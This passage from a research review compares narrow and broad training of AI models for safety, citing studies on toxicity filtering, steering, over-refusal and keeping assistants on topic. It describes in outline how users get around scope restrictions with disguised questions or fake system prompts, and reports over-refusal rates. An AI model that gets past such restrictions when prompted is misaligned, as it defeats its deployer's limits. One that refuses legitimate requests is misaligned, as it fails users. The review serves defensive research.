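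These models were broadly trained. OLMo-2 had trained on 3 trillion tokens of text before the researchers fine-tuned it, and it still picked up the shortcut. The study shows how uniform examples teach a model the wrong cue, but it doesn't compare narrow with broad pretraining, so it can't show that a model trained only on tax law would do worse.

### Safety failures as failures on unfamiliar inputs

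In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut argues that many safety failures result from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. His simplified argument is that developers presumably wouldn't release a system that had behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly afterward, its situation has probably changed. He allows for exceptions, including faults too rare for developers to notice, faults they knew about and accepted, and harm from several systems interacting.

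Plaut's example of missing information is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If someone puts a vase there, the training data doesn't show whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the data, but they can't add everything, and the world keeps changing. Plaut thinks more diverse training would probably help. But his main proposal is that systems should notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help or do something safe, which a narrow model could in principle also do.

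Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital, or both, and kept images from Indiana for testing. The classifiers did significantly worse in three of five comparisons with outside hospitals. These results are more mixed than Plaut's description of the classifiers as doing worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

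| Training images | AUROC on new images from the same source | AUROC at the other training hospital | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Mount Sinai | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| Both | 93% | – | 82% |

The classifier trained on both hospitals had the biggest drop, largely because its original score of 93% was inflated. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images, and networks could tell which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone was enough to score 86%. The broader classifier still had the best score in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so its lead could be due to chance.

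Adding data from another hospital can also make a classifier worse. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, combined four X-ray collections in pairs and measured each classifier's accuracy on the group of patients it handled worst. In 43% of cases, adding the second hospital lowered that accuracy, even though the test included patients from that hospital. In most of these cases, accuracy rose where the hospital was a good guide to the disease and fell where it was misleading. Broader data rules out some wrong rules, but here it also made it useful to learn a new one, guessing the disease from the hospital.

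Plaut's other case is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. He attributes the crash partly to the car's inability to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators.

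The car's software failed much as Plaut describes. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, switching between vehicle, bicycle and "other." Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, and it treated anything labeled "other" as stationary. But these were design decisions, and the NTSB states that the design didn't allow for jaywalkers. The crash is therefore good evidence that a system can fail dangerously in a situation its designers left out, but much weaker evidence about narrow training data.

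### When undetermined behavior does little damage

Defenders of narrow models can accept most of this and reply that unpredictable behavior matters less when a model can't do much. Langosco and colleagues give some support for this by distinguishing a system that loses its abilities from one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal. The first risks only "accidents due to incompetence," whereas the second can use its skills to cause much worse outcomes. They also argue that a system needs fairly diverse training to acquire skills that still work in new conditions. A tax model trained from scratch should therefore fail at other tasks mostly through incompetence.

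The reply doesn't apply to a general model that a company has fine-tuned on tax, because that model keeps its other abilities. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can even make such a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

For a model that really does have few abilities, the reply holds only if people use it where mistakes have minor consequences and someone will catch a bad output before it does harm. That is a reasonable assumption when an accountant reads everything the tax model writes, but it is false when a parent gives a child a dose the model invented, or when the system drives a car. Uber's self-driving system could do little besides steer, accelerate and brake, and a car it was driving killed someone. The NTSB concluded that the danger from the system's limitations depended on the safeguards around it, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking without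 fully replacing it.

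## The case for broad knowledge: a model must recognize a danger to refuse it

Some researchers want models to learn about dangerous subjects, because a model can't reliably refuse a request it doesn't understand. For example, a parent may ask for the largest safe dose of paracetamol, while a poisoner may ask for the smallest fatal one. To answer the parent and refuse the poisoner, a model needs some idea of what an overdose is and how people write when they mean harm. It learns this partly from text about poisonings and crimes, which a strict filter would delete. If the argument is right, filtering makes a model less able to do harm but also makes it harder to predict which requests it will refuse.

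### Knowledge first, behavior second

Wu (2021), in *Filtering vs finetuning*, made this argument using racism as an example. If developers deleted racist documents before pretraining, a user could still ask the model for an essay defending a racist claim, and the model might write it by combining what it knows about essays with similar claims it has read. Wu preferred to keep the racist text, use pretraining to teach the model knowledge, and then use fine-tuning to teach it behavior, such as arguing against the racist claim.

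Wu conceded that this is more work, because developers have to collect good examples, probably with human help, and decide what they want the model to say. But Wu thought filtering only sidesteps that decision, since a filtered model will still respond somehow. In what Wu called a "very imperfect analogy," parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it, not shelter the child from it.

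The analogy leaves out the main reason for filtering, which is to keep a model from learning dangerous skills. Learning about racism doesn't give a child such a skill, but learning to make a nerve agent would. The analogy works better for bad behavior that requires no special knowledge, and researchers have mostly tested the argument on that kind of behavior.

### What a toxicity filter removes

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering out toxic text affects a model's tendency to write such text and its ability to recognize it. They counted text as toxic if it was profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. A classifier scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed those above a chosen threshold.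 For comparison, they tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

They then fine-tuned each model to label text as toxic or harmless, and separately measured how often it continued a prompt with toxic text. The table gives the changes relative to the model trained on everything.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognizing toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
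| Scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic writing with a fairly small drop in recognition. But the drop was mostly on two sets of deliberately difficult examples, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on the other two sets fell by less than 2 points. This fits the argument for broad knowledge, which is mainly about hard cases.

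The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, and the model got worse at answering unrelated questions. But having less text probably isn't the whole explanation. A different filter, which removed documents unlike Wikipedia and books, kept only 46% of the collection, yet recognition improved by 1.8%. In a second collection, removing books, which were among the most toxic sources and made up about 7% of the text, lowered recognition by 1.3%. Removing academic papers, about 13% of the text, left it unchanged.

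Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers should prioritize recognition during pretraining, because later training can curb toxic writing. This is close to Wu's division of labor. Their experiments support only the recognition half of it, because they tested labeling but not whether a model that labels better also refuses better.

### Why Meta filtered Llama 2 lightly

Meta followed similar reasoning for Llama 2, a family of open-weight models it released in 2023. The company left out some sites with a lot of personal information but didn't remove toxic text. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report, says that keeping toxic text made the models useful for more tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and avoided accidentally deleting text about some demographic groups. It adds that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. The report gives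 no figures for this last claim, which is the most relevant one here.

Before safety training, 21% of the smallest Llama 2 model's output on one test was toxic, compared with 15% for Falcon, another company's model of the same size. Meta suspected that its light filtering was partly responsible, and it warned developers not to deploy the base models without significant safety tuning.

Safety training then worked roughly as Wu had hoped. When someone requested a scam email, an early chat version wrote one asking for $10,000. A later version refused and explained why.

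Llama 2 was less successful with harmless requests that looked dangerous. Meta collected 210 of them, including one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack," a kind of candy. The more safety data Meta used, the more of these requests the model wrongly refused, sometimes because of words such as "bomb." On ordinary requests, false refusals stayed at about 0.05%. Llama 2 had presumably read thousands of harmless sentences containing the word "bomb," so a model with broad knowledge may not use it when deciding whether to refuse.

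### Adding 4chan on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text to the training data. They expected this to make the finished model easier to detoxify because of how networks store concepts.

A network turns each piece of text into lists of numbers, its activations, which researchers can treat as points in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. A network usually has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and pushing the activations away from one concept then disturbs others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

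E(i) = the maximum, over all j ≠ i, of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if v(i) is at right angles to all the other directions and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. With N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). Some entanglement is therefore unavoidable, but the training data may affect which concepts are most entangled.

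Li and colleagues first tried this in a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions, where the largest overlap between features must be at least 0.43. Three simple rules generated the training data, each producing four of the features. They made one rule's data rare, then added more of it, training ten networks on each mixture. The rare features started out more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell toward the others' average of about 0.8 as their data increased. Li and colleagues suspected that toxicity is like a rare feature in a model trained on clean text.

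To test this in a real language model, the researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, which has 1 billion parameters. Every version got the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4. They then added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, so that its share of the total ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each mixture twice with different random seeds. General knowledge hardly changed. On a multiple-choice exam, models that had seen equal amounts of text scored 31.2% with no 4chan data and 32.8% with 20%. The models got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the 4chan share rose.

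The researchers then looked for toxicity inside the networks. For each of a model's 384 attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text, they trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the head's activations. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none. But the 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes, and these heads matter most for the next step.

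In that step, called steering, the researchers shifted activations away from toxicity in the 30 heads with the best probes while the model generated text. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP), on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured each model's loss, its error in predicting ordinary web text, to check whether it could still write well. Lower numbers are better in every column.

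| Treatment | Clean: Toxigen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
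| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic on both tests after any of the treatments. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's level. With supervised fine-tuning and preference training, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the test.

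The 4chan model's Toxigen score of 2.63 under strong steering is the most impressive figure but also the most misleading, because the steering damaged this model more than the clean one. Its loss rose by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, which means the probability it typically gave to the correct next token fell by about 46%, compared with 24%. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since these left similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model scored far better on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on RTP (14.28 against 13.33).

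The advantage of the toxic data is clearer with gentler treatments. Weak steering damaged the 4chan model less than medium steering damaged the clean one, and left it much less toxic on Toxigen and about as toxic on RTP. After preference training, the 4chan model was less toxic by more than 11 points on one test and 16 on the other, with almost no extra loss. This is probably the most useful result for companies, since many already train their models on people's preferences.

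Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts that a program had optimized to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attack worked on the clean model 80% of the time and on the 4chan model 82%. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. With so few prompts, the gap between the two steered models could be due to chance. The strongly steered 4chan model's general ability had also dropped the most, which may have made it worse at giving harmful answers too.

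Adding toxic data to an open-weight model is risky because anyone who downloads it can switch the steering off, which leaves the model more toxic than if its developers had left 4chan out. The toxicity scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model could score well by avoiding every sensitive subject, including when a historian asks about racism.

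### Filtered models after safety training

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how well models pretrained on filtered data keep refusing harmful requests after further training. They rated web text from 0 (safest) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way, including on examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school math problems, since even harmless training can weaken refusals.

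The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the math training. Each of the last three rows adds material to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on text rated 4 or 5 | 20.0% |

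Maini and colleagues report that harmful requests almost never succeeded right after safety training, so the filtered model had apparently learned to refuse. But learning math made it lose slightly more of its refusals than the unfiltered model did. These results suggest that filtering made refusals less durable, which is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The filter may also have removed useful facts and variety along with the harmful text, which could account for some of the 5-point difference.

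The additions made a bigger difference than the filter, and they weren't raw harmful text. In one case, the researchers had a language model turn a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains lynchings to a child. A model can learn from this that lynching is terrible without reading anything that celebrates it. If such material is enough, developers can teach a model to recognize a danger and still filter out the worst text. The full set of additions also didn't make the model refuse more often on a sample of 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

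### From toxicity to factual knowledge

All these experiments concern toxicity, and all the models trained on filtered or toxic text had fewer than 2 billion parameters. It is uncertain whether the results apply to factual knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent.

A model trained on data filtered for toxicity can still be toxic, since insulting people takes little specialized knowledge. Li and colleagues' clean model scored 41.40 on Toxigen before any treatment, so it still needed to learn to avoid toxic output. Making a weapon, by contrast, depends on facts that a filter can remove. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model without those facts is unlikely to help even if it never refuses. In that case, failing to recognize a dangerous request would do less damage.

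Recognizing a subject that was left out of training may also be easier than recognizing toxicity. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They argue that a model can learn to refuse medical questions by distinguishing words it has trained on from words it hasn't. That doesn't work for toxicity, because toxic sentences consist mostly of familiar words. In their tests, probes separated medical from nonmedical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

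Finer distinctions suffered more. In small models with 61 million parameters, token filtering made probes substantially worse at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A model like this might recognize that both the parent and the poisoner are asking about medicine, but not that only one of them is dangerous. That is fine for a tax company, which wants its assistant to refuse both. But the argument for broad knowledge still applies to a general assistant, because refusing every medical question would fail the parent.

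A model can probably recognize most dangers without knowing the dangerous details, so the argument for broad knowledge probably doesn't fully apply to facts. For example, a model can learn from news reports that nerve agents kill people without learning how to make them. A careful filter could keep those reports and remove instructions for making the agents, but a crude filter, such as the strict one in *Deep Ignorance*, could delete both.

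Wu predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because they would get better at inferring what they hadn't read. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and filtering had a weaker effect in smaller models. This suggests that Wu's prediction fails for specialized facts, at least up to this size. It could still hold for cases like Wu's own example, a racist essay that a model could assemble from familiar parts.

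The case for broad knowledge is stronger when a filtered model can look things up, because filtering doesn't stop it from using facts in the prompt. If someone pastes in several papers about a pathogen, the model may regain part of the missing ability but still lack the background to see why the request is dangerous. A model with broader knowledge would be more useful to that person if it complied, but it would also be more likely to recognize that it should refuse.

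## The case for a general model restricted to one job

A company can also restrict what an assistant does rather than what its underlying model learns. On this view, the model behind a tax assistant can learn plenty of medicine as long as the finished product discusses only tax. The model then keeps the knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous request, along with reasoning skills that a model trained only on tax documents might lack. The company can also change the assistant's scope without pretraining a new model.

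### Safety depends on where people use a model

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns what a general model could do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make bombs.

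Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it. For example, a phishing email may say only that a project deadline is close and the recipient should click a link. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

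They would therefore put most defenses against misuse outside the model, in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also favor monitoring accounts, because an investigator who can look through hundreds of one user's requests has much more evidence than a model judging a single request.

The phishing example counts against narrow training as well as refusal training, since a model trained only on business letters could write the same email. But the argument is weaker when the answer itself is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material. They do apply the argument to biological weapons, reasoning that the information is already online and the laboratory work is the hard part. That reasoning gets weaker as models become more useful in the laboratory. They also exclude cases where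 people rely on bad medical advice, because they think it makes sense to study the model itself in those cases. Their argument therefore doesn't cover a parent who receives a dose the model made up.

Keeping an assistant on topic should be easier than preventing misuse in general. Whether an email is part of a fraud depends on facts the model can't see, but the model can usually tell if a question is about tax by reading it. The company can also tell the model what the assistant is for.

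*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the surrounding system and others in the model itself. Open-weight models, for example, need safety measures in the model because anyone who downloads one can run it without the company's instructions and filters. Restricting a general model therefore can't replace data filtering when the concern is what other people will do with the weights. The approach suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and wants to limit it to one job.

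In a LessWrong post, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues argue that assistants should decline everything outside their purpose. They draw an analogy with computer security, where engineers block access by default and permit only what each user needs because nobody can list every possible attack. Their proposal applies Casper's whitelist to an assistant's behavior instead of its training data.

### Teaching a model what to reject

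Yunis and colleagues at IBM compared several ways to build such a whitelist. They sorted requests into ten kinds, such as summarizing a text or working out the result of a described function. For each experiment, they chose an accept set of requests the model should answer and a reject set of requests it should decline, usually 2,048 examples each, and kept other kinds for testing.

The simplest method was a system prompt that named the permitted tasks. The researchers kept this prompt in place for circuit breaking and three other methods:

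- Supervised fine-tuning was plain refusal training, with one fixed refusal.
- In preference training, the model saw an answer and a refusal for every request and learned which to prefer.
- A probe used activations from every layer to decide whether a request should go through, and left the model unchanged.

Circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of rejected requests, has a two-part objective. Let r(x) be the model's activations for request x before this training and r′(x) the activations afterward. For an accepted request a and a rejected request b, the two penalties are:

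L(accept) = ‖r(a) − r′(a)‖²

L(reject) = max(0, cos(r(b), r′(b)))

Training minimizes a weighted sum of these penalties, and the weights change as it proceeds. The accept penalty is the squared distance between old and new activations, so any change in how the model processes a permitted request increases it. The reject penalty uses the cosine, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations for a rejected request are (1, 0), moving them to (0.8, 0.6) reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.8, and moving them to (0, 1) reduces it to 0.

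This objective doesn't specify what the model should write instead of an answer, so circuit breaking tends to make the model repeat the same token rather than politely refuse. The researchers counted such output as a rejection. The accept penalty also preserves the original model's faults, so if the model wrongly declines some permitted requests, it will probably continue to do so.

The table shows results for Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. In one trial, the permitted set contained six kinds of language task, and the reject set contained math problems and described functions. The other trial swapped the two sets.

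| Method | Language permitted: wrongly rejected | Language permitted: unseen kinds rejected | Math permitted: wrongly rejected | Math permitted: unseen kinds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
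| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Every method except the system prompt rejected at least 95% of new requests of the kinds in the reject set. Some methods generalized badly, rejecting far fewer requests of kinds outside that set. The figures for these unseen kinds are rough because only two were left to test, question answering and general requests such as recipes.

Fine-tuning did worse than the system prompt alone when the reject set contained only math and functions. Those examples fit both "reject math" and "reject everything except the permitted tasks," and the model apparently learned something closer to the first rule. With six kinds of language task in the reject set, the fine-tuned model rejected 52% of unseen requests, but the permitted tasks had also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. In a separate experiment, Yunis and colleagues kept sentiment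 analysis as the permitted task and made the reject set more varied without making it larger. Fine-tuning then did much better, so the improvement came from the added variety.

A company should also include requests in its reject set that resemble the permitted ones but fall outside the job. When the researchers permitted only one kind of summary, such as summaries of news, the trained methods distinguished it well from other kinds if the reject set included other summaries. Without those examples, circuit breaking and the probe usually did better than plain fine-tuning. For the tax assistant, a question about how much paracetamol to give would be a more useful example than a request for a poem.

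Users may also try to get around the restriction, for instance by adding a fake system prompt or starting with an on-topic exchange. Circuit breaking and the probe generally resisted these attempts best, but no method was close to perfect. Circuit breaking changed the model's activations throughout a prompt, while fine-tuning and preference training changed them only near the end, which may explain its advantage. But circuit breaking was hard to tune, and a small change in the number of training steps could greatly change its results. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless the available examples lack variety.

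These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Other experiments give the ranking some support. Delcourt and colleagues tried similar methods on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and also found instructions unreliable. Their probes distinguished science and technology questions from others with more than 90% accuracy.

Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, found that probes also work when a single document sets the scope. They gave models news articles with questions that looked relevant but that the article didn't answer. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model detected these questions about as well as a 70-billion-parameter model did when asked directly. The comparison favors the probe, because it was trained on roughly 15,000 labeled questions and the larger model had no such training. Still, the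 small model's activations contained information about scope that the model often failed to use when asked.

### Off-topic questions in disguise

Many companies rely on a system prompt instead of training their assistant, as Lei and colleagues did for their 21 assistants. Each prompt described the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't discuss, and how to decline, with examples. The researchers tested the prompts on 20 open-weight models, using 3,351 exam questions and disguised versions written by another language model.

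Lei and colleagues report in their summary that models missed 12% of the plain questions and 71% of the disguised ones, but their detailed results don't support either figure as an average for all the models. The 12% is the English average for just three large models, Llama-3.3 (70B), Qwen-3 (235B) and Gemma-3 (27B). Those three missed 83% of the disguised questions, and 71 is the difference in percentage points between 83% and 12%. The 12 models in the main comparison, two from each of six families, missed on average about 30% of the plain questions and 74% of the disguised ones, which makes the assistants look less reliable than the summary does.

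The benchmark's score also gives credit for answering legitimate questions. It is the harmonic mean of the share of in-scope questions accepted, A, and the average share of off-topic questions refused, R:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

Qwen-3 (235B) accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions. It refused 99.32% of plain off-topic questions and 28.70% of disguised ones, so its average refusal rate, R, is (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01. Its score is the harmonic mean of its acceptance rate and R, which is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so an assistant can't score well by accepting everything or refusing everything.

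The table gives this and other results in English, including some for closed models, whose weights aren't public.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| Qwen-3 (8B) | 87.52% | 98.96% | 45.95% | 79.28 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |
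| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |

The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 scored higher than the version almost 30 times its size. It refused more disguised questions, but it also refused about one in eight legitimate ones, compared with one in a hundred for the larger version. A company that wants to avoid turning customers away might reasonably prefer the larger version despite its lower score. Mistral's higher score came with even more wrong refusals, about one in four legitimate questions.

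The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 are the best evidence here for the general-model approach, because they show that a system prompt can restrict a strong model well, even against these disguises. But Lei and colleagues warn that a high score isn't enough to call a model safe for its job. They transformed an off-topic coding question further and got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer it.

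A model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it will stay on topic. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 78% of disguised questions but only 8% of plain ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. Qwen-3 (32B) refused 97% of plain questions without reasoning and 38% with it, while the 30B version's refusal rate rose from 82% to nearly 100%. A company would therefore have to test the exact model and settings it plans to use.

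Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. After a human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3 (70B) answered a disguised off-topic question, Lei and colleagues asked it other off-topic questions in the same conversation. Its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. A test that uses a new conversation for every question would not detect this drop.

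Some of these failures are easy to fix. When the researchers followed each user message with a reminder to focus on the system prompt, Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4% and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. But the same reminder cut Gemma-3 (27B)'s acceptance of legitimate questions from 74% to 37%, so a company can't assume that a fix for one model will work on another.

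### Newer models and overlapping rules

Models released since then still make mistakes when a request is partly in scope. A parent might ask the tax assistant whether paracetamol is deductible and how much to give a child. The assistant should answer the tax question and decline the dosage question. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *Beyond Single-Policy*, using 30 simulated companies, each with about 29 rules in the system prompt. Five recent models made mistakes 2.4% to 4.2% of the time when a question involved one rule, and 15.9% to 49.3% of the time when one question combined the same requirements.

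The nine models in the main test had an average error rate of 33.1%. GPT-5.5 did best and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst. When a model erred, it usually either gave forbidden information along with the permitted information or withheld both.

The researchers had looked for difficult combinations, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary customer would get a bad answer. When they generated questions from the same companies' rules with a simpler method, the two models they tried made mistakes 4% of the time, compared with 32% on the harder questions. But the automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found. Overlapping rules are common in practice. Nearly half of 1,000 labeled cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one rule, and those were about three times as likely to go wrong. Liu and colleagues also put 30 of their harder questions to each of three American city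 governments' public chatbots, which got 44 of the 90 wrong.

Rewording the instructions may not help much. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested eight models as agents, which take actions to reach a goal, and told them which actions were off limits. Violation rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points between casual messages and formal briefs, but by more than 50 points between models. Both versions stated the limit clearly, though, and vague instructions could well do worse.

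Giving the model an explicit "out of scope" option can help more. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested models that sort requests by what the user wants. Each model accepted a request only if its confidence passed a threshold, set to keep errors on accepted in-scope requests near 5%. Qwen3.6-27B accepted 16.5% of out-of-scope requests without the option and 3.5% with it. For another model, hosted by its provider, the rate fell from 31% to 19.5%. Two smaller models accepted 3% or less of out-of-scope requests without the option, but they also accepted only 61% and 66% of in-scope requests.

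A company can also put a separate filter in front of the model. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes classifiers that detect off-topic prompts and are trained on examples written by a language model. This lets a company build a filter before it has any users, but the generated examples may not match what those users ask. The method also has trouble when the system prompt is very open-ended, because it is unclear what counts as off-topic.

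### A small model that checks a large one

None of these methods is guaranteed to work against a trick nobody has tried yet. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde and colleagues propose a system with such a guarantee. It combines a capable general model, L, with a small model, G, trained from scratch only on text from the permitted domain. L writes the response, and G helps decide whether the user sees it.

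Suppose L writes a response y, with N tokens, to a prompt x. The system calculates how probable y is according to each model, but G doesn't see the prompt. The user gets the response only if:

log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

The company chooses the threshold k. If a response fails, L generates another, and after T failed attempts in total the system declines to answer. G is expected to assign fairly high probability to on-topic text and very low probability to off-topic text, so an off-topic response that L is likely to generate should produce a large ratio.

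The guarantee follows from this rule. A response can pass only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so a single try returns y with at most that probability. With T tries, the probability is at most T times as large. If M is the whole system, then for every prompt x:

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't include the prompt, so no prompt can raise the limit. Suppose k = 2, T = 1 and an off-topic response has 20 tokens. If G gives each token a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰, and the system returns the response with probability at most about 10⁻²⁸. If L gives each token a probability of 0.1, L on its own would produce the same response with probability 10⁻²⁰. An on-topic response to which L and G give 0.1 and 0.05 per token passes, because its log ratio is only 1 per token, below k = 2.

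Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as L and a 184-million-parameter model as G. Without the check, L answered 73.4% of a medical benchmark correctly. Requiring the limit to be at most 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic response in their test set lowered the score to 66.7%, because the system rejected some correct answers. A limit of 10⁻¹⁰ lowered it to 47.7%.

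G was much worse than L at answering medical questions, so it couldn't have replaced L, but it only had to tell medical text from other text. This is a promising use for narrow training because the small model's ignorance of other subjects makes it a useful check, and the large model still does the work that requires broad ability.

However, the guarantee limits only the probability of each particular response. There are countless off-topic responses, and their probabilities add up, so an assistant with a limit of 10⁻⁵ could go off topic more often than once in 100,000 requests. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total probability, so they certify the worst case in a sample of off-topic responses. The limit is also useful only if G gives off-topic text a low probability, which isn't certain for every kind of unfamiliar text.

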